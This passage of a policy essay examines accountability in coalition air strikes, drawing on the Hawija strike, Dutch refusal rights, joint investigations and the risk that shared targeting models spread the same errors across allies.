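A common audit record would let investigators trace a decision across borders. Each ally could keep its secrets, as long as both used the same reference number for the target and recorded what they had sent, received and withheld. Hawija also shows that such a record is only as reliable as the practices used to keep it. The Dutch Ministry of Defence told the Sorgdrager commission that video taken by a Dutch F-16 on the morning after the strike no longer existed. According to the ministry, the video had been in the archives of two air bases all along, and a later inquiry found no intent to hide it.

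According to the same letter, only one of more than 500 Dutch after-action forms mentioned suspected civilian casualties, because units reported only what they or a partner had observed. Engineers who used such forms to train or test a targeting model would conclude that air strikes almost never hurt civilians.

A right to refuse is the most direct protection for a smaller ally, and the Netherlands already had one. It has since told its red card holders more explicitly to ask about the intelligence and the risk to civilians before agreeing. But a refusal may only pass the strike to another ally. If Airwars is right, another country turned down the Hawija mission, and its refusal did not protect the people who lived near the factory. The coalition should attach each refusal and its reasons to the target file, so that the next ally sees them. Some governments would prefer to refuse quietly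 to avoid embarrassing a partner they depend on, but being open would be less awkward if the rule applied to everyone.

The Tornado inquiry showed that allies can investigate jointly, but the dead were allied airmen, and both governments needed to know what had gone wrong to keep flying together. After Hawija, a Dutch minister asked for investigation reports from the US defense secretary, who declined because the Netherlands lacked the "appropriate security clearances". Allies could avoid such refusals by agreeing before an operation that a few cleared investigators from each country may see the full file if a strike goes wrong.

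An ally can also investigate much of a strike alone. Just Security praises a Dutch investigation of a strike in Mosul for visiting the site and interviewing witnesses, which US inquiries have rarely done. Such an investigation can show who died and what the building was, but only the owner of the intelligence can explain why the building was on the target list.

### One system or several

Common systems could make allies more accountable to each other. If all allies use the same format, an image keeps its date when it passes between headquarters, and an investigator can compare what each commander saw. When one ally's analyst reports a fault, it can be fixed for every ally within days. If each ally uses a different system, each might have to discover similar faults separately, perhaps after a bad strike. Allies that buy a system together can also demand test results as customers, which gives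 them more leverage than they would have if they received targets as a favour.

When allies share a system, one error can spread to all of them and look confirmed. Suppose the owner's model lists 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors. Five wrong targets go to the ally. If the ally checks them against different sources and also catches 90%, it will strike about one wrong target for every two lists. If it uses the same model and data, it may catch only 10% of the remaining errors and strike four or five wrong targets per list. The second approval then makes the file look more reliable but barely improves it, as the Patriot crews' agreement did over Karbala.

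Allies can get most of the benefit without the worst of this risk by sharing formats, test results and fault reports while keeping some of their checks separate. An ally that can't afford its own targeting model can still pay for a few analysts, a legal adviser at the headquarters and a source of images that the shared model does not use. At Hawija, keeping separate checks would have meant filling two posts in Qatar. Separate checks take longer than accepting a partner's target list, and a small air force may have to fly fewer missions.
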